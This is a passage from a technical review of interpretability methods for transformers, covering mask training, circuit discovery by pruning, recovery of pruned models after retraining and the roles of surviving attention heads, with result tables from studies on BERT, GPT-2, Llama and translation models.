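The proof starts by approximating a single matrix, using a 2020 result from Pensia and colleagues. They showed that zeroing entries in two consecutive random matrices can make their product approximate any given matrix if the middle dimension is large enough. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and pruning chooses which terms to include. The same method works for attention, because a head's attention weights depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. Wen and colleagues use two random layers to approximate each layer of the target and prune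 the other $2L$ layers until they pass their input on almost unchanged. They then bound how much each layer can magnify errors from earlier ones, and make the early errors small enough to keep the total below $\varepsilon$.

The pass-through layers can sit at any depth, so for any one weight matrix in the random transformer, there are two prunings that leave that matrix the same but compute different functions. Nobody could tell these prunings apart by studying that matrix alone.

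The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mask exists, but the experiments on images and translation show that optimisers often find good ones. The theorem also requires masks over single weights, and a mask over whole heads is much more limited in what new computations it can create. Cao and colleagues got high accuracy on two language tasks from a mask with just 72 entries, one for each large matrix in BERT. Seventy-two yes-or-no choices are too few to encode a grammar, so most of the ability must have come from BERT's trained weights or from the small classifier they trained with the mask. Still, the example with five heads shows that a few choices can be enough when the task is simple.

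### Circuit discovery by pruning

Mask training is now used for circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapted Cao and colleagues' method to this purpose. It dropped the trained classifier, scored the masked network by its divergence from the full model or by a task-specific measure, and replaced the zeros with outputs from a corrupted prompt.

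Haider and colleagues' method also uses corrupted prompts. For "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", the corrupted version has 1901 as its first year. Each part of the network then outputs

$$h_i = m_i\, h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^{\text{corrupted}},$$

so a part that is off behaves as if it had read the other prompt. They train masks for whole blocks, heads and single neurons at once, 55,465 values in all for GPT-2 small. The training objective combines the divergence from the full model, a term that rewards a clear margin between the right answer and the wrong one, and the penalty on size.

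| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | Feed-forward blocks kept (of 12) | Accuracy | Divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the right name | 34 | 6 | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Choose the pronoun that fits a name | 32 | 3 | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| Give an end year after the start year | 9 | 6 | 99.2% | 0.048 |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit assigns more probability to right answers than to wrong ones. It is high in all three cases, but the divergence from the full model is about ten times larger for names than for years.

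Haider and colleagues warn that replacing the outputs of pruned heads with zeros or means might lead the mask to learn a new solution, as in random networks, instead of finding the model's own. This is one reason they use corrupted prompts, which make a pruned head supply evidence for the wrong answer that the remaining parts have to overcome. This makes the test harder, but the optimiser can still select any set of parts that overcomes that evidence, and the margin term rewards right answers whether or not the full model gives them.

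The circuit for names also differs from the one Wang and colleagues traced by hand. It has no heads in layer 8 (counting from 0), where they found two heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Similar heads in layer 7 may have been enough. If two heads are interchangeable, the penalty on size favours dropping one, so a head's absence from the circuit doesn't show that it does nothing in the full model.

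### Telling a found mechanism from a made one

Papers often compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random subgraphs tested against it. This shows that the search worked, but it can't show that the full model uses the circuit. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in an untrained network, which stayed at chance with a random mask and reached 95.3% with an optimised one. The 2026 paper got better evidence by removing each circuit and leaving the rest of the model on. Accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. The full model therefore needs something in those circuits, although a removal that disrupts the model generally would have the same effect.

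To test directly how much the mask can learn by itself, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on a randomly initialised BERT. They reset either the layers alone or both the layers and the word vectors. The scores are percentages, and the masks cover whole neurons.

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and word vectors reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label each word's part of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
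| Find which word each word depends on | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Find names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

A subnetwork of BERT can label parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, but the score is only 6 points lower when the layers are random, because the word vectors already separate most nouns from most verbs and the classifier can use them. The high accuracy alone is therefore not strong evidence that BERT's layers contain a mechanism for this task. For dependencies between words the gap is 33 points, which is much better evidence that the layers learned something useful for the task. The subnetworks' locations support this, since they were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, with a different pattern for each task, but spread evenly across the random layers.

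In circuit discovery, the score is often agreement with the full model. For this control, the mask search on the random model should then use the trained model's outputs as its target. If it uses the random model's own outputs, it only measures how closely the masked random model can match the unmasked one.

Masks can overfit, so they need to be tested on held-out inputs. Zhou and colleagues had to stop training early on two of their networks because of overfitting, and Haider and colleagues trained their 55,465 mask values for the name task on only 200 prompts, then tested the result on 1,000 others. But held-out inputs can't rule out that training the mask created the mechanism, because a newly created function may also generalise well. For example, the 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits was measured on test images.

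Whether a circuit repeats the full model's mistakes is more informative than its accuracy. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly, and so do two circuits. The first makes the same ten mistakes as the model, and the second makes ten different ones. Both match the model's accuracy, but the second differs from the model on 20 prompts. Rewarding only right answers during training doesn't push the circuit to reproduce the wrong ones, so shared mistakes are good evidence that the circuit works as the model does. If the model rarely fails at the task, this test needs harder prompts.

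In Haider and colleagues' comparison of methods, one circuit usually gets the answer right even though its output probabilities are far from the full model's. They found it with DiscoGP, which trains masks over single weights and over the connections between components. On the name task, the circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 93.1% of prompts, but its divergence from the full model was 6.69, which means the tokens the full model expects are typically several hundred times less probable in the circuit. A method that masks only connections reached 95.2% with a divergence of 0.17. DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros instead of corrupted outputs, which may explain some of the difference. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech.

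Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. They trained small models on Python code with most weights held at zero, then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 tasks. One circuit determines how to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. That average shrinks as more tokens without brackets come in, so they expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and the unpruned model did. This would be hard to explain if the mask had merely assembled a convenient solution from the parts it kept.

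Repeating a search shows how much of the resulting circuit depends on chance. Haider and colleagues started the search from five different random settings on Llama-3.2-1B and found highly consistent sets of heads. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that even two identical runs on a vision transformer disagreed on about 3% of its 74,160 mask entries, because computations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Small differences between two circuits therefore need no further explanation. Larger ones could mean that the search is unreliable, or that the model has several interchangeable parts and the optimiser finds different ones each time. Swapping parts can help distinguish these two explanations. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), replacing the heads in each circuit with others from the same layer left 30 of 32 circuits no better than chance. The weights had been retrained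 around the circuit, which probably made the chosen heads harder to replace, but the same test can be used with fixed weights.

Getting the same mask from every random starting point is limited evidence that the original model uses those heads for the behaviour, because training on the same data with the same objective can produce the same new solution every time. Repeating the search on different prompts for the same behaviour is a stricter test than changing the starting point.

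## What recovery after retraining shows, and the controls it needs

Mask training can only choose among parts a network already has, but training the remaining weights after removing heads can also teach them something new. A regained score is therefore evidence of spare capacity, the ability of the remaining weights to learn a removed function. In the toy network of the first section, head A learned part of head B's job this way.

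Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found an extreme case of recovery after removing neurons instead of heads. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find names in text, and ranked its neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words. Zeroing the weights of the top half cut the model's F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining on the same fine-tuning data raised it to 0.915. The drop shows that the trained model depended on those neurons, but someone who saw only the scores before removal and after retraining might conclude that the neurons had done nothing.

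The recovered ability may also be more basic than the function of the removed parts. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed heads and feed-forward units from Llama models and found that retraining on general instructions improved school mathematics scores slightly more than retraining on mathematics problems did. They suspect that the pruned models had partly lost the ability to give a coherent answer, and that much of the recovery consisted of regaining it.

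### Four comparisons

Experimenters can learn something about the removed heads from a regained score only by comparing it with the scores of other networks. Four such comparisons are useful, and each tests a different explanation for the recovery.

| Compare with | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| The same network without an equal number of random heads | The remaining weights can make up for almost any heads |
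| The same network without heads that fixed-weight tests found important | The remaining weights can relearn even what the network relied on |
| The full network after the same extra training | Extra training raised the score and hid a real cost |
| A network of the pruned shape with random initial weights | The data can teach the task without any inherited weights |

The comparison with random removal comes from *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), which studied image classifiers. According to the paper, if a method removes only unimportant filters (the image network's counterpart of heads), performance should drop little, and the network should recover fully, quickly, and with little data. Random removal did about as well as the leading methods on all four counts, so the paper attributes the recovery to the network's plasticity and not to the choice of filters. Recovery speed and the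 amount of data used are worth recording for heads too, because two pruned networks can reach the same score after very different amounts of training.

The comparison works only if both networks get the same training. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) took a simple 2017 method that removes the filters with the smallest weights, and retrained the pruned network with a better learning-rate schedule. It reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet, higher than seven of the ten newer methods listed at a similar level of pruning. If a paper copies its random-pruning baseline from someone else's experiment, the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the learning rates.

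Extra training can also make a harmful removal look beneficial. In one of the two GPT-2 models that Lo and colleagues tested, the removal lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, and eight epochs of retraining then raised it to 0.507. The original model had only three epochs of fine-tuning, so the additional epochs may explain its entire shortfall against the retrained model. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* controls for this well by also continuing to train the full model. One run used as many tokens as the pruned models received, and another lasted as long as their training, including the time spent choosing heads. The full model's perplexity was 22.56 in both runs.

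Xu and colleagues found that inherited weights lost almost all their advantage over random initialisation when about 81% of a language model's parameters were removed and both models were trained on the same 50 billion tokens. At that level of pruning, we can learn very little about the original network from a good score after retraining. The same can happen in a small model with an easy task. Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, cut each layer of a four-layer transformer from 32 heads to 10 and fine-tuned it to 81.50% accuracy on film reviews. A model that had 10 heads from the start reached 82.13%.

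### Good, random and bad subnetworks of BERT

The best-known test of whether the choice of heads matters after retraining is by Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT on each of nine GLUE tasks and scored its heads with the measure that Michel and colleagues had used, extended to feed-forward blocks. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one feed-forward block at a time, then heads alone and blocks alone, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score. This gave them three kinds of subnetwork:

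- a "good" one, made of the parts that survived;
- a random one of the same size;
- a "bad" one, made of the parts that did not survive, plus enough random survivors to reach the same size.

Each subnetwork was first tested without further training. Its weights were then reset to their values from before fine-tuning, and it was trained on the task. The full model's accuracy was 0.84 on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

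| Subnetwork | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| "Bad" | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The "good" subnetwork scored 16 points higher than the "bad" one before retraining, but the two were level afterwards. An experimenter therefore can't use the retrained score on this task to identify which parts the fine-tuned model had relied on.

The surviving weights still mattered. Prasanna and colleagues trained a randomly initialised BERT cut to the size of the "bad" subnetwork, and it reached only 0.63 on MNLI. Its average over the nine tasks was 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the "bad" subnetworks. Pretraining had evidently left something useful even in the parts that the importance scores ranked lowest.

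One limit of the experiment as evidence about heads is that it also removed feed-forward blocks, and the two affect each other. When Prasanna and colleagues removed only heads, they kept 90% of the score with about 22% of the heads, but they needed about 49% when they also removed feed-forward blocks. The three scores after retraining therefore come from subnetworks that mix heads and blocks, and a "bad" subnetwork may have done well because of its blocks.

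Because the experiment resets the weights ("rewinding", in Renda and colleagues' terms) instead of continuing from their final values, it tests whether each subnetwork can learn the task from the beginning. "Recovery" is therefore a loose word for the result. The full model's ordinary fine-tuning is a reasonable match for the subnetworks' training, since neither builds on an earlier round of fine-tuning. A disadvantage of this design is that pruning can lower the score more with retraining than with fixed weights. On STS-B, which measures how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences, the "good" subnetwork scored 0.80 before retraining and 0.75 after it, with large differences between runs.

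The subnetworks also overlap. If the "good" one keeps a share $s$ of the parts, and $s$ is at least one half, only $1 - s$ is left over for the "bad" one, which has to borrow the rest. The borrowed share of the "bad" subnetwork is

$$\frac{s - (1 - s)}{s} = \frac{2s - 1}{s}.$$

Most of the "good" subnetworks contained between 50% and 70% of the model. When the "good" and "bad" subnetworks each contain 60% of the model, a third of the "bad" one also belongs to the "good" one. At 70%, the share is 57%. Random subnetworks of these sizes share even more with the "good" one, on average 60% and 70% respectively. This overlap makes similar scores after retraining less surprising.

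The "good" and "bad" labels are unreliable. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the search with five random initialisations of the small classifier on top of BERT. The five runs' agreement on which heads survive was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a head in the "bad" subnetwork of one run could easily be in the "good" subnetwork of another.

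MNLI also gave the most striking result of the nine tasks, so it isn't typical. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the "good", random and "bad" subnetworks reached 0.89, 0.84 and 0.77 after retraining. The result also doesn't extend to removing single weights. When Prasanna and colleagues kept or removed weights by size, retraining brought the three kinds of subnetwork to 0.84, 0.76 and 0.62 on MNLI. The "bad" subnetwork scored about the same as the randomly initialised model, which makes sense because that subnetwork consisted largely of weights close to zero.

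### Much smaller subnetworks

Overlap is less of a problem in a second experiment, which kept only the heads and feed-forward blocks that had survived pruning in all five runs. These subnetworks had between 10% and 30% of the model's weights. Prasanna and colleagues compared them with subnetworks of the same size made from the parts least likely to survive, and with random ones drawn from the remaining parts. The table gives the scores after retraining.

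| Task | Training examples | "Good" | Random | "Bad" | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 400,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
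| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 7,000 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Is one sentence a paraphrase of another? (MRPC) | 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,700 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Even after retraining, the choice of parts made a large difference on CoLA (0.49 against 0.13) and STS-B (0.80 against 0.13). Prasanna and colleagues stress that "bad" and random subnetworks did nearly as well as "good" ones on six of the nine tasks. But on three of those six (MRPC, RTE and WNLI), no subnetwork did much better than always giving the most common answer, so the similar scores there mean that little could be learned with so few parts. The choice of parts therefore mattered on three of the six tasks where the small subnetworks learned something.

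The randomly initialised BERT scored 0.00 on CoLA, 0.14 on STS-B and 0.59 on QNLI, close to the small "bad" subnetworks, although it was larger. So the "bad" parts seem to have contained little that retraining could use on these three tasks. On MNLI, the small "bad" subnetwork scored 14 points higher than the random BERT, so similarly low-ranked parts could be useful for another task.

The amount of training data may explain much of this pattern. With 400,000 examples, a subnetwork can reach a good solution from many starting points, while with 7,000 it needs to start with weights that are already useful. QNLI doesn't fit well, because it has more examples than SST-2 but a gap of 26 points between "good" and "bad". Task difficulty probably matters too. Even the randomly initialised model got 0.78 on SST-2, presumably because single words often reveal whether a review is positive. To test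 the effect of data size directly, one could retrain the small MNLI subnetworks on only 10,000 examples and see whether a gap opens.

Results from pruning heads alone also suggest that small datasets are only part of the reason. In *Know What You Don't Need*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2020) removed half of BERT's heads before fine-tuning, choosing them either at random or with a trained selector, and left all feed-forward blocks in place.

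| Task | Full model | Random half removed | Selected half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| CoLA | 57.8 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| STS-B | 88.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| MRPC | 85.8 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
| RTE | 65.7 | 65.8 | 67.9 |

Removing heads at random lowered scores by about five points on CoLA and MRPC, both small datasets, but by less than one point on STS-B and not at all on RTE, the smallest of all. These figures are means of five random draws, and Zhang and colleagues report that some draws did well while others did much worse. An experiment with a single draw could therefore have suggested either that the choice of heads matters or that it doesn't.

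### Removing heads from the important layers

Translation models can recover from even larger random removals. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) trained two models with 144 heads each, removed heads at random, and fine-tuned for 30 epochs. Each score is the mean of three random selections of heads.

| Heads removed | English to Russian (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
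|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 25% | 29.59 | 28.19 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 |
| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 |
| 87% (one head left per layer) | 27.47 | 26.92 |

Removing 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between draws. The gain of 0.50 after removing a quarter of the heads is harder to attribute to chance. But the baseline is the model before fine-tuning, so the 30 extra epochs of fine-tuning could explain the gain, and could also be masking harm from removing 60%. Budhraja and colleagues don't report results for the full model trained for 30 more epochs, which are needed to tell.

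Budhraja and colleagues did include a version of the comparison with important heads. Voita and colleagues had found that heads matter most in the lower layers of the encoder and decoder, and in the upper layers of the attention that connects them. Budhraja and colleagues removed heads mainly from the other layers in one test and mainly from these layers in another.

| Heads removed | Mostly kept in important layers | Mostly removed from important layers |
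|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither choice is consistently better. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that the importance of a head, as earlier studies describe it, often doesn't mean the head is hard to prune. That is a fair conclusion about pruning with retraining, and people who only want a smaller model can act on it. But the paper gives no scores from before the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the earlier studies were wrong about importance. Removing heads from the important layers may have done far more damage at first, which 30 epochs of fine-tuning then repaired.

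The comparison is also a weaker test than it sounds because it defines importance by layer, not by head. In the reversed condition at 60%, the lowest three encoder layers still had one, one and two heads. The model may need only a few heads in the right layers to relearn what the pruned heads did there.

Budhraja and colleagues found that removing a random half of BERT's heads lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across four GLUE tasks (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2). They kept all the feed-forward blocks, so this supports the idea that the recovery in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment did not depend on pruning heads and blocks together. However, Budhraja and colleagues left out CoLA and STS-B because results on them tend to be noisy, and the choice of parts in the small subnetworks mattered most on those two tasks.

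Location did matter in one respect. Removing all heads from BERT's middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. When heads were removed from four layers, accuracy on QNLI was 86.1% for middle layers and 90.5% for outer layers. The remaining weights apparently compensate less well for the loss of heads across neighbouring middle layers, although this is weak evidence about any single head there.

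### Whether even weight change means even takeover

Budhraja and colleagues measured how far each surviving head's query, key and value weights moved during fine-tuning of BERT on MNLI, since any heads that did most of the compensating might be expected to change most. When they removed whole layers of heads, the average change in any two remaining layers differed by less than 10%, and heads near the removed layers did not change more than distant ones. They conclude that the surviving heads share the compensation roughly equally.

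The measurement is too indirect to support that conclusion. It leaves out the output projections and the feed-forward blocks, either of which could have compensated for much of the removal. It also covers only pruned models. Fine-tuning would change the heads of an intact BERT too, so part of the even change may be unrelated to the pruning.

The optimiser can also make changes look even. Adam, the one Budhraja and colleagues used for their translation models and the usual choice for BERT, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient $g$, so that roughly

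$$\Delta w \approx -\eta\, \frac{\text{average of recent } g}{\sqrt{\text{average of recent } g^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. In the toy network, suppose that head A's multiplier on $x_1$ goes from 6 to 9.6 while head C's multiplier on some input that is nearly always zero goes from 0 to 3.6. Both have moved by 3.6, but head A has done almost all of the compensating.

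Experiments on fine-tuning in general confirm that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training random sets of parameters changed them by about as much as training a selected set, but hardly changed the tokens that the model predicted. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that the parameters that change most are not closely connected to the task. In a language model trained on mathematics, *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared the 1% of channels whose weights had changed most with the 1% whose activations differed most for a given ability. The two sets overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 1%, so the two measures are related, but only weakly.

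A better test is to undo some of the changes and measure what happens. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the same method could work for a pruned transformer. Let $w$ be the weights just after the removal and $w'$ the weights after retraining, with the mask in place throughout. For a set $S$ of surviving heads, the experimenter builds two further networks. The first uses $w'$ everywhere except in $S$, where it goes back to $w$. The rise in its loss is the cost of reversion. The second uses $w$ everywhere except in $S$, where it uses $w'$. Writing $w_S$ for its weights, the share of the recovery that $S$ can provide by itself is

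$$\frac{L(w, m) - L(w_S, m)}{L(w, m) - L(w', m)}.$$

Applying a selected set of fine-tuning changes on its own can give a different result from undoing that set in the fine-tuned model. Random sets of the same size serve as a control for both tests. Fine-tuning on charts raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. The selected changes alone could restore a substantial part of this gain, but undoing them lowered accuracy only slightly. Other changes must have been able to compensate for their loss, much as backup heads compensate for a removed head.

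After retraining, the response to place names was spread unevenly across the neurons that Lo and colleagues studied. It reappeared mostly in earlier layers than before, and often in neurons that had already responded to similar words. This is weaker evidence than a reversion test would give, because it shows which neurons respond, not which ones the model needs. Still, it is a reason to doubt the default assumption that heads contribute equally to recovery.

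### When the score does not come back

Failed recovery is more informative about the removed heads than successful recovery. If the training loss stays high after retraining from the final weights, the removed heads were contributing, at least as a group (see the first section). The failure also suggests that the remaining parts could not learn the missing function from the data and training they were given, though they might have learned it under other conditions.

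In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) report an informative failure. Instead of deleting attention heads from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512, they replaced heads with recurrent components, then trained the new model to imitate the original. An attention head can look back at every earlier token, while a recurrent component carries forward a fixed-size summary. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the original model's. "Retrieval" tasks rely more on finding information in the text, and "knowledge" tasks rely more on facts and common sense.

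| Attention heads kept | Knowledge | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101.4% | 49.2% |
| The 10 most important for retrieval | 101.3% | 95.0% |
| All 96 in layers 1, 6 and 11 | 100.8% | 82.1% |
| All 128 in layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 101.3% | 98.3% |
| All 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% |

The last row, the full-model control, rules out the training procedure as the main cause of the failure in the first row. Without any attention heads, the model matched the original on knowledge tasks but scored only 13.2% on a simple test of looking up a value by its key, compared with 99.3% for the original. The recurrent components could learn what knowledge tasks require but not precise lookup, at least with this amount of memory and training.

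The failure shows that the model needed some attention heads to learn lookup, but not that it needed particular ones. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads by zeroing them one at a time and identified two with high impact, in layers 4 and 9 (counting from 0). The model that kept layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 had neither, yet it reached 98.3% on retrieval, so other heads could replace those two. Position still had an effect, since 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 recovered less than the ten best-ranked heads did.

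When a pruned model fails to recover, an experimenter should check whether more training, another learning rate or more varied data would help before concluding that the remaining parts can't do the task. Prasanna and colleagues trained their larger "bad" subnetworks for six epochs instead of three, and the average score went from 0.682 to 0.679. Too few passes over the data probably didn't cause the low score, although additional examples might still have helped. In Bick and colleagues' experiment, limited memory is another possible cause. With 20 attention heads in place, shrinking the recurrent components' summary from 64 numbers to 4 lowered the retrieval score from 95.8% to 81.0%. A summary larger than 64 numbers might therefore have raised the 49.2% scored by the model without attention.

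If an experimenter deletes every attention head and puts nothing in their place, no amount of retraining can teach the network to copy a word from earlier in the text, because nothing else moves information between tokens. If some heads remain, the architecture still allows them to learn to copy, so a failure to learn must be due to their number, their position or their training.

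## Whether surviving heads still do what they did before retraining

After retraining, a pruned network can reach its old score with the remaining heads dividing the work differently. This is a problem for a popular argument from Voita and colleagues, that the heads that survive pruning must have been the important ones in the original network because they have recognisable roles. The argument is still current. In 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* described their method as automatically identifying the essential heads.

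### Three roles and a penalty on heads

Voita and colleagues studied translation models with 48 encoder heads, in six layers of eight. Before removing any, they looked for heads with one of three roles:

- A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same neighbouring token (the one before or the one after) at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head finds the word in a particular grammatical relation, such as the subject of a verb, at least 10% more often than a rule that always guesses the relation's most common distance.
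- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

In an English-Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule.

They then gave each head a gate $g_i$, which works like the random mask values in mask training. Starting from the fully trained model, they minimised

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0 \mid \phi_i),$$

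where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\phi_i$ determines how likely gate $i$ is to be open. The penalty on open gates, with strength $\lambda$, is also the kind used in mask training, but here the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ as well as $\phi$. By the end, each gate was almost always open or almost always shut, so they could test the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

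In the first experiments, only the encoder heads had gates, and Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of removed heads. On the WMT data, a standard translation benchmark, keeping 10 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, keeping 4 heads lowered it by 0.25 and left at least two of the six layers with no attention.

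With the decoder frozen, functions could not move into it, but they could still move among the surviving encoder heads or into the encoder's feed-forward blocks, which kept training. Roles did move between heads. The subtitle model with 17 heads still had all the roles found earlier, but in smaller models some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. One head can meet both definitions because few tokens are verbs with subjects, so it could attend to the subject at those verbs and to the next token almost everywhere else.

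### What "pruned last" measures

Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned, "confirming their importance directly". Each of their models comes from a different setting of $\lambda$, not from removing heads one after another from a single network, so the heads "pruned last" are those that remain under the strongest penalties.

Closing an open gate lowers the penalty by $\lambda$, so removing a head improves the overall objective if the loss rises by less than $\lambda$ once the rest of the network has adapted. Whether a head survives therefore depends on how much the loss rises without it after retraining, which can differ greatly from how much the head contributed to the original network. In the toy network of the first section, with a correlation of 0.9, head B contributed more than head C, but after retraining, removing B raised the loss by 3.04, compared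 with 9 for C. With a penalty of 5 per head, the best choice is to remove B and keep C.

The roles reported for heads in the pruned models also describe those heads after retraining. The figure showing these roles groups the surviving heads by function but doesn't trace individual heads, so a head that tracks subjects in the 17-head model may have done something else before retraining.

Some roles would survive even if heads were pruned at random. Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same grammatical relation. If five of 48 heads share a role, keeping 17 at random would preserve at least one of the five 90% of the time. A role with only one head would survive 35% of the time. To show that the method favours specialised heads, researchers would need to remove random heads, retrain in the same way, and count the roles that remain.

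Separate evidence from the original network makes the conclusion more plausible than pruning alone would. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the predicted word's score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest, and the positional heads were mostly among them. Retraining can't have influenced this result. But the relevance scores are shares within a layer, so they can't be used to compare heads in different layers, and they don't measure how other components react when a head is missing.

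The pruning experiment shows that an encoder with few heads can translate well when those heads cover neighbouring words, grammatical relations and rare words, and that training can combine these roles in one head when heads are scarce. This is useful for designing small translation models, but it doesn't show which heads had these roles in the full model, or whether the heads without a recognisable role contributed there. The pattern may also be specific to translation, since Prasanna and colleagues found that the heads surviving in BERT did not necessarily encode meaningful linguistic patterns.

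### Two definitions of importance

Experiments with fixed weights had suggested a weaker link between importance and recognisable roles. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off single heads of BERT in 2019, and on most tasks the most important head in a layer tended not to be interpretable. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues suggest that both findings can be right because the studies use different definitions of importance. Kovaleva's experiment measures a head's importance with all other heads fixed, while the gate method lets them adapt.

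They offer this as a conjecture, and it is plausible. But one experiment used BERT and the other used translation models, and one removed single heads while the other removed dozens. Measuring both kinds of importance on the same model would show how much of the conflict comes from the definitions.

Wen and colleagues see advantages on both sides but consider the adaptive definition more practical, because ordinary training never requires a network to work with one head missing. They also argue that heads may represent something jointly, so the others should be fine-tuned to adjust when one is disabled. They are right that heads may work jointly, but this is a better reason to remove heads in groups than to fine-tune the rest, and an experimenter can remove groups with fixed weights too.

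Their objection to the adaptive definition matters more here. If the other heads change too much during fine-tuning, they no longer match the original heads one to one. Findings about a head's role and importance in the pruned model may then not apply to the original head, even if both have the same layer and number in the code.

### Learned and random choices at equal head counts

If the gates found heads that are hard to replace, the heads they chose should do better than a random selection of the same size. In a second set of experiments, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the English-Russian model. They then trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. Budhraja and colleagues later removed random heads and fine-tuned, and in one experiment they copied the head counts from these models. The table gives the change in BLEU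 from each paper's full model, which scored 29.6 for the first two columns of results and 29.09 for the last two.

| Heads kept | Learned choice | Same layout, from scratch | Random, copied counts | Random, all kinds of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 | −0.87 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 | −1.12 |

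(The head counts in the last column are approximate, because Budhraja and colleagues give percentages there.)

With the copied counts, random choice looks clearly worse than the learned choice. At 36 heads it lost 1.14 BLEU, about twice as much. But the two papers list the three kinds of attention in different orders, so the counts for decoder and encoder-decoder heads may be swapped in the random models. Budhraja and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the heads among the kinds of attention. At 36 heads their scores were within 0.09 BLEU of each other, so a swap probably matters little there. At 26 heads they differed by up to 0.88, so it could matter more.

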